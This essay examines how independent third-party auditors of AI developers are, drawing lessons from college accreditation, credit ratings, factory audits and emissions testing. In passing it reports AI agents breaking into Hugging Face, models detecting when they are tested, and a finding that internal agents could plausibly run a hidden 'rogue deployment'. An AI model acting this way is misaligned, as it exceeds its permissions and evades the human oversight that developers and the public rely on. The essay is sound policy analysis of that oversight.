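# Independence of third-party AI auditors from the developers they assess, with lessons from college accreditation

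## AI audits, the organisations that carry them out and who pays

In an AI audit, an outside organisation examines a company that trains advanced AI models (a "developer"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The auditor checks whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard, then reports a conclusion.

Third-party AI audits are new, and few binding rules govern them. Developers usually choose their own assessors and decide what they may see, and some developers also pay them. American college accreditors have worked under similar conditions for decades. An accreditor is a private body whose approval a college needs before its students can receive federal aid, and fees from colleges fund its work. Colleges and AI companies have little else in common, but the accreditors' record gives some idea of what happens to outside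 judgement when the organisation under review supplies the money and much of the evidence.

### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what an audit should cover. Several of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so the paper partly promotes their own services, but its definitions are careful. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit combines the two systematically and needs information that the developer does not publish. The paper grades audits by how much the auditor takes on the developer's word, which can vary a great deal.

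Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and harms that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside a developer's own systems even if it never goes on sale. Auditors therefore need to see how staff use unreleased models, who can access the files that make up a model, and how managers decide that a model is safe enough to release. To do this, they have to read governance records and interview employees as well as run tests.

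Developers also test their own models, which they know better than any outside auditor does. Brundage and colleagues attribute the problems with internal testing partly to groupthink and partly to incentives. A company that wants to launch on a certain date has a reason to press its safety team to narrow a test or sign off early. Outside auditors can also compare developers, which no internal team can do.

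A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. An evaluator might measure how well a model finds software flaws without checking whether the developer kept its promises about guarding that model. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around the model as on the model itself. Models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Apollo, an evaluator that specialises in covert misbehaviour by AI systems, points to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform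 for sharing models, well before there was a final version to test.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and people began to describe this work as an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* rejected that description and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation would need. Its more recent work goes much further. For the Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, its staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to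 start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR was investigating a risk across several companies and did not certify, as an auditor would, that any of them complied with a standard.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The two bodies do not issue opinions on whether a company as a whole keeps its commitments, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the staff and speed to do so.

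### Independence, and four ties that can weaken it

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and the same distinction applies to AI auditors. An auditor is independent in fact if it bases its judgement only on the evidence. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider who knew its ties would have no good reason to doubt that judgement. An auditor who shares a flat with the developer's engineers may judge honestly but still not appear independent. Another may have no ties to disclose but privately hope for a job with the developer, and so appear independent without being so. Since nobody can inspect an auditor's motives directly, rules on independence mostly deal with ties that outsiders can see.

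An assessor's most obvious conflict of interest is financial. An assessor paid by a developer has a reason to keep it as a client, and one that owns shares in the developer has a reason to want it to prosper. Donations can create a similar interest indirectly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard of minimum operating conditions, allows this.

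A developer can influence an evaluator that takes no money, because the evaluator needs access. It needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and will need permission again for the next one. Bak-Coleman considers the hope of future access a means of influencing current findings. The developer can have this influence without threatening anyone.

People move between developers and evaluators. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), a critic, quotes that disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to stand aside. Even evaluators that take no money from developers can be criticised for other ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi,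 2026) reports complaints that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI catastrophe.

The last tie is the developer's control over publication. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Both terms have legitimate security reasons, since publishing a way to break a safeguard before it is fixed could help attackers. They also mean that the developer gets the report before the public does.

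Developers tend to define independence mainly by money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve for evaluators who work on the developer's premises with the developer's models.

### Who assesses developers, and who pays them

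METR relies on donations from foundations, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and from individuals. It also receives some public money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. An older post by Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, described a looser policy, under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR does accept help in kind from developers. They give it what it calls significant free tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Since October 2026 Anthropic has also supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace.

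AVERI takes a similar approach to funding. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

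In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, because it believes a functioning industry of evaluators has to support itself financially. Apollo accepts no payment that depends on the result, and no separate grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating it. The published norms do not limit how much of Apollo's income may come from one client.

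Apollo has also become more commercial. In January 2026 it announced that it was changing from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that venture investors had financed a new product arm, which builds tools for monitoring AI coding agents, and that it would first seek customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents. A developer could therefore be both the subject of an Apollo evaluation and a buyer of its software. To offset these commercial interests, Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and may put its mission first, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research.

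FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, agrees with Apollo that developers should pay. It argues in *We are committed to transparency* that when a charity tests a rich company's product for nothing, donors are subsidising the company, a point that is hard to dismiss. So it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical. It caps income from them at 10% of its annual revenue, so it could lose every such client and survive. It also keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. METR would presumably answer the subsidy argument by saying that independent funding lets it choose its own questions, a benefit it stresses. However, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree when AI companies' salaries were soaring.

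Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations. Its *Support Us* page also lists paid or contractual relationships with government agencies and large AI companies, including Google.

Funding is less clear for two of the four organisations in OpenAI's current pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for testing and monitoring AI systems. About 20% of its revenue is earned, according to Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, and both developers and governments have used its tools. That percentage alone does not show how much of the money comes from companies it might assess. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site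 at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. The passage he quotes on Goodfire's role doesn't mention payment, but a team whose findings are mainly for the developer is closer to a consultant than to an auditor, regardless of who pays. He also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

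The clearest case of a developer paying its evaluator is Anthropic, which in September 2026 named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. This is planned spending by both companies, not a fee to Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though the company says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies pay each other, and a damaging finding about Claude would concern a product that Accenture has rolled out to its own staff.

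The British and American government institutes are publicly funded, so they have no clients to lose. Like the other organisations listed, they still rely on developers for early access to models. If that access counts as support in kind, every organisation that studies unreleased models receives some support from developers.

| Assessor | Form | Cash from developers | Support in kind from developers |
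|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Refuses it | Free tokens, model access, equipment and workspace |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Refuses it | Credits for using models |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Generally asks for market rates | Model and staff access |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Charges market rates, up to 10% of revenue | Access to some unreleased models |
| Epoch AI | Research institute | Some contracts; mostly grants and donations | Unclear |
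| Transluce | Nonprofit | Unclear; about 20% of revenue is earned | On-site access at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Company | Unclear | Access to model internals at OpenAI |
| Accenture | Commercial firm | Anthropic pays directly | Employee-like access |
| UK and US institutes | Government | No client fees; public budgets | Early model access |

Developers pay only some of the organisations that audit them. METR and AVERI, two of the most prominent, refuse developers' money, so the ties to examine are their access to developers' systems, their staff and the terms on which they publish.

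These arrangements became much more important in 2026. In July Illinois passed a law that will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and leaves them to hire the auditors. In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The first teams have since started work, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot was much more restrictive than its chief executive had promised.

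## How colleges are accredited, and how far AI audits resemble it

AI audits are too recent to show how outside assessors behave when a finding would seriously hurt the company that gave them access. Accreditors have longer experience, but how far it applies to AI depends on how college reviews work and why so much public money came to depend on them.

### One accreditation cycle

A college seeking accreditation applies to an accreditor of its choice and, if approved, becomes a member and pays annual dues (Rounds, *Q&A*, 2025). It also pays fees for reviews. Accreditors can add to this income with conferences, grants and help from sponsoring organisations (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States*, 2024).

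Colleges also help accreditors set their standards, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States*. *Regional Accreditation Standards*, a comparison of accreditors' handbooks by the research organisation Ithaka S+R, found that the number of standards ranged from 18 at one accreditor to 182 at another. Some standards are precise, while others leave much to interpretation. One requires colleges to "use multiple measures to document student success" without specifying how to apply them.

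The review typically begins with the self-study, a detailed report in which the college explains how it determines whether it meets the standards and what it plans to improve. A visiting team reads the report, decides what needs a closer look and then goes to the campus. The visitors are generally unpaid volunteers. Most are academics and administrators, and some are practitioners or members of the public. They can question students, staff and managers about issues from the self-study, and they usually finish by discussing their findings with the college's president or a dean.

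The visitors report on the college's strengths and weaknesses and recommend what to do, but the accreditor's board, often called a commission, makes the decision. It can grant, renew, refuse or end accreditation, or choose something in between, such as probation. A college can typically appeal.

Accreditors also monitor colleges between full reviews. They may ask for annual reports, which can include financial statements, and they return early if a review left problems unresolved. Some changes, such as a new owner, a first move into online teaching or a new branch campus, need separate review. Accreditors repeat the full review after a few years, or as many as ten.

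If a college falls short, the accreditor must warn it in writing and set a deadline. Rounds cites Bay State College, which the New England Commission of Higher Education put on probation in 2022 for failing two standards. The commission withdrew accreditation the next year, citing a decline in enrolment and a budget deficit. Few cases end with a college losing accreditation, but the reasons were typical. Ithaka S+R notes that accreditors usually sanction colleges over money, not teaching.

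### How private associations became gatekeepers

In the late nineteenth century, Americans did not agree on where high school ended and college began, and the country had no education ministry to decide. Colleges formed voluntary associations to set the boundary themselves and made peer review a condition of membership.

The federal government started to rely on these associations in 1952. Congress had just passed a law to pay for the education of Korean War veterans, and officials had to decide which colleges qualified. They drew up a list of accreditors whose judgement they would accept. Congress used the same test for student loans in 1958, and the Higher Education Act of 1965 extended it to new aid programmes for non-veterans.

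For most of this period, the law set few, if any, conditions for accreditors. In 1992, after evidence of fraud and abuse involving for-profit colleges, Congress wrote into law what accreditors had to examine, though the Department's regulations already contained much of it. In 2008, Congress added requirements on transparency and on fair procedures for colleges facing sanctions.

By then many colleges needed accreditation to survive. The Congressional Research Service reports that 5,918 institutions were eligible for the main federal aid programmes in the 2022–23 academic year, and that these programmes made about $114.1 billion available to students in the 2023 financial year. Ithaka S+R now puts the figure at more than $120 billion a year. Seven accreditors oversee the colleges that enrol over 95% of students at accredited institutions.

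Accreditors share oversight of colleges with the states and the federal Department of Education. States license colleges and are responsible for protecting students as consumers. The Department checks that colleges manage federal aid properly and "recognizes" accreditors, meaning it decides whose approval counts. Accreditors judge the education itself. Federal law bars the Department from controlling what colleges teach or telling accreditors what graduation rate to demand. Accreditors can therefore approve colleges with very different results. Rounds reports that some accredited colleges graduate more than 90% of their students and others fewer than 10%.

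### What the two have in common

Like accreditors, some AI evaluators charge the organisations they assess. Even those that refuse payment depend on the developer for information. An accreditor's visiting team works from the college's own report, and an AI evaluator works with the models, records and staff that the developer makes available. Accreditors are somewhat better placed because they can check the college's account against federal data on student outcomes, whereas outsiders have no such database for an unreleased model.

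The two fields also recruit assessors from a limited circle. The people best able to judge a university have usually worked in one, and many of those who understand the most advanced AI models have worked for a developer or know people who do. But accreditors rely on peer review, while AI evaluators mostly work for organisations separate from the developers. A professor can inspect another college without learning much that would help a competitor, but Google's engineers could learn a lot from inspecting OpenAI's unreleased models. Using separate organisations avoids this most direct conflict of interest, but it leaves a much smaller pool of people to draw on.

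Finally, outsiders rely on a verdict that they cannot easily interpret. Childress and Pisacreta (2026), in *Improving Oversight in Higher Education*, write that students and families know little about what accreditation means, although some colleges use the appearance of approval to attract applicants. The Department of Education warns students that accreditation does not guarantee that other colleges will accept their credits or that employers will hire them. An AI company's customers could be similarly misled by an announcement that outside experts examined a model, even if the experts had two weeks and saw only part of the system.

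### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference is that AI auditors have far fewer potential clients than accreditors, which makes the independence problem worse for AI. One large accreditor, the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges, oversees more than 750 institutions. If all of them paid the same dues, losing one would reduce that income by about 0.13%. An audit firm with four developers as equal clients would lose a quarter of its income. Real dues and fees are not equal, but no plausible adjustment closes that gap. FAR.AI's cap on income from developers is one way to limit this dependence. One advantage of having so few developers is that journalists and regulators can follow every audit, which nobody could do for nearly six thousand colleges.

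Colleges have also had less freedom than AI developers to choose who assesses them. Until 2020, federal rules tied the largest accreditors to particular regions. Colleges have had more choice since then, but Ithaka S+R finds that most stay with one accreditor indefinitely. A college that wants to switch must justify the change. ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education's Proposal on Accreditation* (2026) explains that, under the draft of the Department's latest rule, the college must show reasonable cause, and a wish to avoid enforcement does not qualify. An AI developer in a voluntary arrangement can simply stop inviting an evaluator, so its evaluators have more reason than an accreditor to fear losing the work.

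When the U.S. Department of Education loosened the rules, it expected that colleges with poor results might look for more lenient accreditors. The Department's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026) reports that fairly few colleges changed accreditor after 2020. That is mildly encouraging, but changing accreditor is slow and laborious, so it offers limited reassurance about a market in which a developer can switch evaluators between models.

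Accreditation is becoming more like that market. In October 2026 the Department issued a final rule that makes it easier for colleges to change accreditors. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that new accreditors will no longer need two years of activity before applying for recognition. They can instead qualify by meeting criteria such as having standards, procedures and at least one applicant. The rule takes effect in July 2027. The Department expects competition to improve accreditors, which may happen if colleges seek out the most demanding ones, but colleges could just as well choose the most lenient.

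Accreditation gives a college access to public money, while a favourable AI audit usually gives a developer only good publicity. An accreditor that withdraws its approval may close a college and strand its students, so it has a strong reason to hesitate. An AI evaluator is freer to be blunt because it can publish a critical report without putting anyone out of business. But a developer can do without an evaluator, whereas a college that wants federal aid needs an accreditor. For now, this probably matters more than the evaluator's freedom to be blunt. Laws that require audits will change the balance. If a developer needed an auditor's approval before it could release a model, it could no longer refuse to be audited, but it would care much more about who did the auditing. The auditor would also have an accreditor's reasons to hesitate before failing anyone.

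It is also easier to check an accreditor's judgement afterwards than an AI auditor's. If an accreditor approves a college where hardly anyone graduates or repays their loans, this will eventually appear in the figures. The most serious harms from AI are rare or have never happened, so a lenient auditor can look competent for years. When no disaster follows a favourable audit, neither the public nor a regulator can tell whether the auditor was right or lucky, which makes the problem worse for AI than for colleges. Some AI failures do leave evidence, however. An auditor who had vouched for OpenAI's containment of its agents would have had to explain the break-in at Hugging Face.

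The contrast is smaller in practice, because accreditors make little use of the figures they have. Childress and Pisacreta found that accreditors regularly collect data on student outcomes, but that accreditors' presidents treat the data as useful context and do not base decisions directly on it. The federal figures are typically one to two years old. In one western accreditor's letters to colleges, findings of non-compliance were less likely to cite standards on student outcomes than standards on finances or governance. Practices such as benchmarking against similar colleges and publishing results were associated with small improvements that soon faded. An earlier Ithaka S+R study had found a more positive link between public data and college performance. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it suggests that better measurements would not be enough for AI auditors, and that someone would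 also have to decide in advance what result counts as a failure.

The remaining difference is that AI developers change their products much faster than colleges change. A review every several years makes some sense for a college, but AI developers release new models every few months, and an audit of last year's model may reveal little about this year's. Frequent assessment gives the developer more chances to reward or punish an evaluator by granting or withholding access, and it leaves the evaluator less time to look beyond what the developer has prepared. Embedding assessors inside the company keeps their knowledge current, but it also puts them in daily contact with the people they are assessing. On the whole, speed makes independence harder to protect, though it can also help expose mistakes sooner. A lenient verdict on a college can stand for ten years, whereas a different evaluator can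 expose a mistake in an AI audit when the next model is released, provided that the developer lets that evaluator in.

Accreditors review major changes at a college, such as a new owner or a first online course, without waiting for the next full cycle. This practice would be worth copying in AI audits. An audit could lapse, or need a partial repeat, when the developer trains a much more capable model or weakens a safeguard. The hard part would be deciding which changes are big enough, and the developer would usually be the first to know about them.

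### The case for peer review

The Trump administration is critical of the existing system. Nicholas Kent, the Education Department's chief higher education official, says that accreditors have "effectively served as a cartel to protect their interests" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). Colleges do pay for the system, help write its standards and supply most of its reviewers, but there are good reasons why they built it that way.

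One reason to use reviewers from within a field is their expertise. A civil servant can check whether a college has balanced its budget, but judging whether its chemistry degree teaches enough chemistry takes a chemist, and most chemists who know about degrees teach at colleges. Similarly, an AI auditor who has never worked with large models will struggle to notice what is missing from a developer's account. Rules that excluded everyone with a past connection to the industry might produce independent auditors whom developers could easily mislead.

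Peer review also keeps politicians at a distance from the curriculum, and recent events have strengthened this argument. The new federal rule requires accreditors to consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and forbids them to enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. Dozens of higher education groups had objected that the changes could crush traditional peer review and violate colleges' independence. Supporters reply that some accreditors were pushing political agendas of their own, and that accreditors should concentrate on whether students graduate and find good jobs. Whoever is right, an assessor can be independent of the organisations it assesses and still be under pressure from the government. This concern applies to AI too, especially if officials start to grade chatbots on their politics. It is a weaker objection to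 government tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because there is no academic freedom to protect.

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that the associations set out to help colleges improve, not to police them on behalf of taxpayers. The Department of Education still lists "a culture of continuous improvement" among accreditation's functions, along with involving staff in evaluating and planning their own institution. A college that wants to improve has good reason to describe its weaknesses honestly, and it can sensibly ask colleagues from other colleges for advice even if it already knows them.

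A college has much less reason to be candid in its self-study when the accreditor reading it can cut off its students' aid. Ithaka S+R notes that little rigorous research links particular accreditation practices to student performance, so it is hard to say how much accreditation now improves colleges, or how much of that improvement was lost when accreditors became gatekeepers for student aid.

AI developers also need outsiders who help them improve. Close cooperation is fine in this kind of work, which includes Goodfire's at OpenAI, but it becomes a problem if someone later treats the work as proof that the company is safe. Congress repurposed accreditation in a similar way in 1952, when it tied public money to reviews that colleges had designed for one another. It took Congress forty years to write detailed conditions for the reviewers into law.

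## How a fee from the assessed company can change an auditor's findings

An auditor that finds a serious fault at a client can lose money whatever it does next. If it reports the fault, the client may hire someone else. If it hides the fault and the truth comes out, it may face fines, lawsuits and the departure of other clients. Nelson (2010), in *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing*, also treats auditors as weighing incentives. A purely self-interested auditor would report the fault only if

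*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. Reporting raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, and that client's future business is worth *V*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an audit firm learns that a developer's safeguards do not work as claimed. If the firm says nothing, it has a 5% chance of being found out, which would cost it $20 million. If it reports the fault, its chance of losing the developer's business, worth $10 million, rises by 30 percentage points. The expected cost is $1 million for silence and $3 million for reporting, so the firm says nothing. The table shows what happens when the conditions change.

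| Illustrative case | Expected cost of hiding the fault | Expected cost of reporting it | Self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% × $20m = $1m | 30% × $10m = $3m | Hide |
| Chance of detection rises to 20% | 20% × $20m = $4m | 30% × $10m = $3m | Report |
| Client cannot dismiss the auditor | 5% × $20m = $1m | 0% × $10m = $0 | Report |
| Detection at 20%, but the client would also buy $10m of other services | 20% × $20m = $4m | 30% × $20m = $6m | Hide |

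In this example, reporting becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of detection passes 15%. Heavier penalties could have the same effect, but with detection at 5% the loss would have to exceed $60 million, and a small firm would go bankrupt before it paid that much. Specialist AI evaluators are small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at about 15 to 20. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, even a small chance of detection makes reporting the cheaper choice.

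The fee for the current audit does not appear in the inequality, because the firm collects it either way. A promise that payment will not depend on the result, such as Apollo's, is therefore not enough. As Brundage and colleagues also point out, an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. For an evaluator that takes no money, the prospect of future access to models can create the same incentive.

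The inequality also leaves out the auditor's conscience. Many auditors would report the fault even if doing so lost them money, but a fee can soften the findings even of auditors who would never knowingly hide a fault.

### Lenient findings from honest auditors

Unconscious bias is the best-studied explanation of how a fee can change an auditor's findings. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) present "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor might accept a client's explanation of one odd result, then find the next explanation easier to accept, without ever deciding to mislead anyone.

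Experiments support the idea that people believe their own biased judgements. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private conclusions were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that they were not just saying what their side wanted to hear. The trade publication CFO describes another experiment, which simulated the sale of a company. Students who played the seller's auditors valued the company 30% higher than other groups did, despite the offer of a reward for accuracy. Professional training might reduce such a bias, but the wish to keep a long-standing client, which the students did not have, might increase it.

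Expert witnesses face a similar problem. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how working for the prosecution or the defence can make experts feel part of a team. They may then give more weight to evidence that supports their side and disregard the rest. This would be a particular danger for an assessor who spends weeks among a developer's staff.

If auditors don't notice their own bias, heavier penalties will do little to reduce it. An auditor who sincerely thinks a weak safeguard is adequate doesn't consider the risk of being caught, because it believes it has nothing to hide. A second opinion may help, and so would removing the tie that caused the bias.

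A client can also get a lenient verdict without influencing anyone, by choosing an auditor who is already lenient. Suppose five honest auditors look at the same safeguard and only one considers it adequate. If the developer hires that one, the public gets a sincere opinion that most experts would reject. The auditor may never learn why the developer chose it. In practice, selection is hard to distinguish from bias. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that court records show that experts lean to one side but not why, and lawyers have obvious reasons to look for experts who already agree with them.

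This kind of selection is easy in AI auditing because experts still disagree about what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Standard terms would make audits easier to compare, but a developer could still pick the most lenient firm that accepted the terms.

Finally, the client can narrow what the auditor examines. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two audits of hiring software. Pymetrics, a vendor, helped frame its auditors' questions in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue, another vendor, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled public communication about the results. Critics said that HireVue focused on fairness and drew attention away from whether its product was valid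 at all. A report on such an audit can contain only true statements and still give readers a better opinion of the product than a full audit would justify.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings are an unusually clear test of what happens when the payer changes. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors use the rating to decide what interest they will accept. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for ratings. Moody's switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

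*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

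The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. The increase reduced the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The inequality predicts this pattern, because an agency would least like to lose those clients.

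However, higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default once issuers paid them. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information, so the agency might raise a rating because it has learned good news about the issuer.

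The two accounts are partly compatible, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also give them the benefit of the doubt. The information argument is worth taking seriously in AI because outsiders know little about unreleased models. But a developer can share information without paying the assessor, as four developers did with METR for its Frontier Risk Report.

### Factory audits by who paid

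Clothing brands and other large buyers often send auditors to check whether their suppliers lock fire exits, employ children or underpay workers. Either the buyer or the factory may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

Researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, accounting for the auditors' training and experience, whether the audit was announced, and other factors. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, an average of 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

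Short and colleagues found that buyers nearly always decided who would pay for an audit, and their interviews indicated that the decision did not depend on a factory's record or attitude. This reduces the concern that better-run factories might be more willing to pay for their own audits, although nobody assigned the payer at random. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides more direct evidence, finding that pollution audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a central fund.

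An 8% difference is modest. Teams of men and women found 7% more violations than all-male teams, so the makeup of the team mattered about as much as who paid. But the buyers in this study had commissioned the audits for their own use, and they kept some power over the auditing company when the factory paid. An AI developer that hires and pays its own auditor and announces the results has more influence than these factories had, so the effect could be larger in AI, though this study can't be used to estimate how much larger.

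The figures also include only violations that auditors reported. They do not show whether the missing 0.6 violations were serious, such as blocked exits, or minor, such as unmarked aisles, and some of the difference may come from unclear cases that auditors decided in the factory's favor. Severity would matter a great deal in an AI audit, since a single serious fault could be a reason to delay a release.

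### Emissions tests and the fear of losing customers

Vehicle inspectors can have a reason to be lenient when customers can easily go elsewhere. New York State requires emissions tests but licenses private garages to carry them out. Because the state also fixes the price, at the time about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, garages can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by offering a discount.

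*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. The test fee was the smallest part of what the station could lose. Repairs and servicing on one popular model cost over $2,200 a year, and gross margins were typically 50%, so a loyal customer could be worth about forty times the higher test fee each year.

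Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

Further comparisons suggest that the fear of losing customers was responsible. Competition had no significant effect on stations that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles. It had little or no effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. The effect was concentrated among older cars, for which the rules made the test easier to manipulate. New stations, which had yet to build a clientele, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

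*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. Chile's government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each local market, and it deliberately added competitors in 13 of the more than 50 markets studied. When a new company arrived, the chance that a car would pass at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose by about 5 points from a base of 90%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution at nearby monitors rose by about 20%.

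The effect in Chile was strongest where a single company had previously held a monopoly. Barahona and colleagues think this explains why American studies found so little effect. Most American stations already had many competitors, so many were lenient before another one opened. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies compete, they also found virtually no effect, despite other evidence of misconduct there. Competition as a whole can therefore have a large effect even when adding one competitor has a small one.

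This is a warning for AI auditing, which has only a handful of qualified firms. Adding a second or third firm that developers accept could change auditors' behaviour far more than adding a hundredth. The Illinois law makes audits compulsory but lets developers choose whom to hire, much like the arrangement that produced lenient emissions tests. The findings also count against the US Department of Education's hope that more competition will improve accreditors, at least if most colleges want an easy review.

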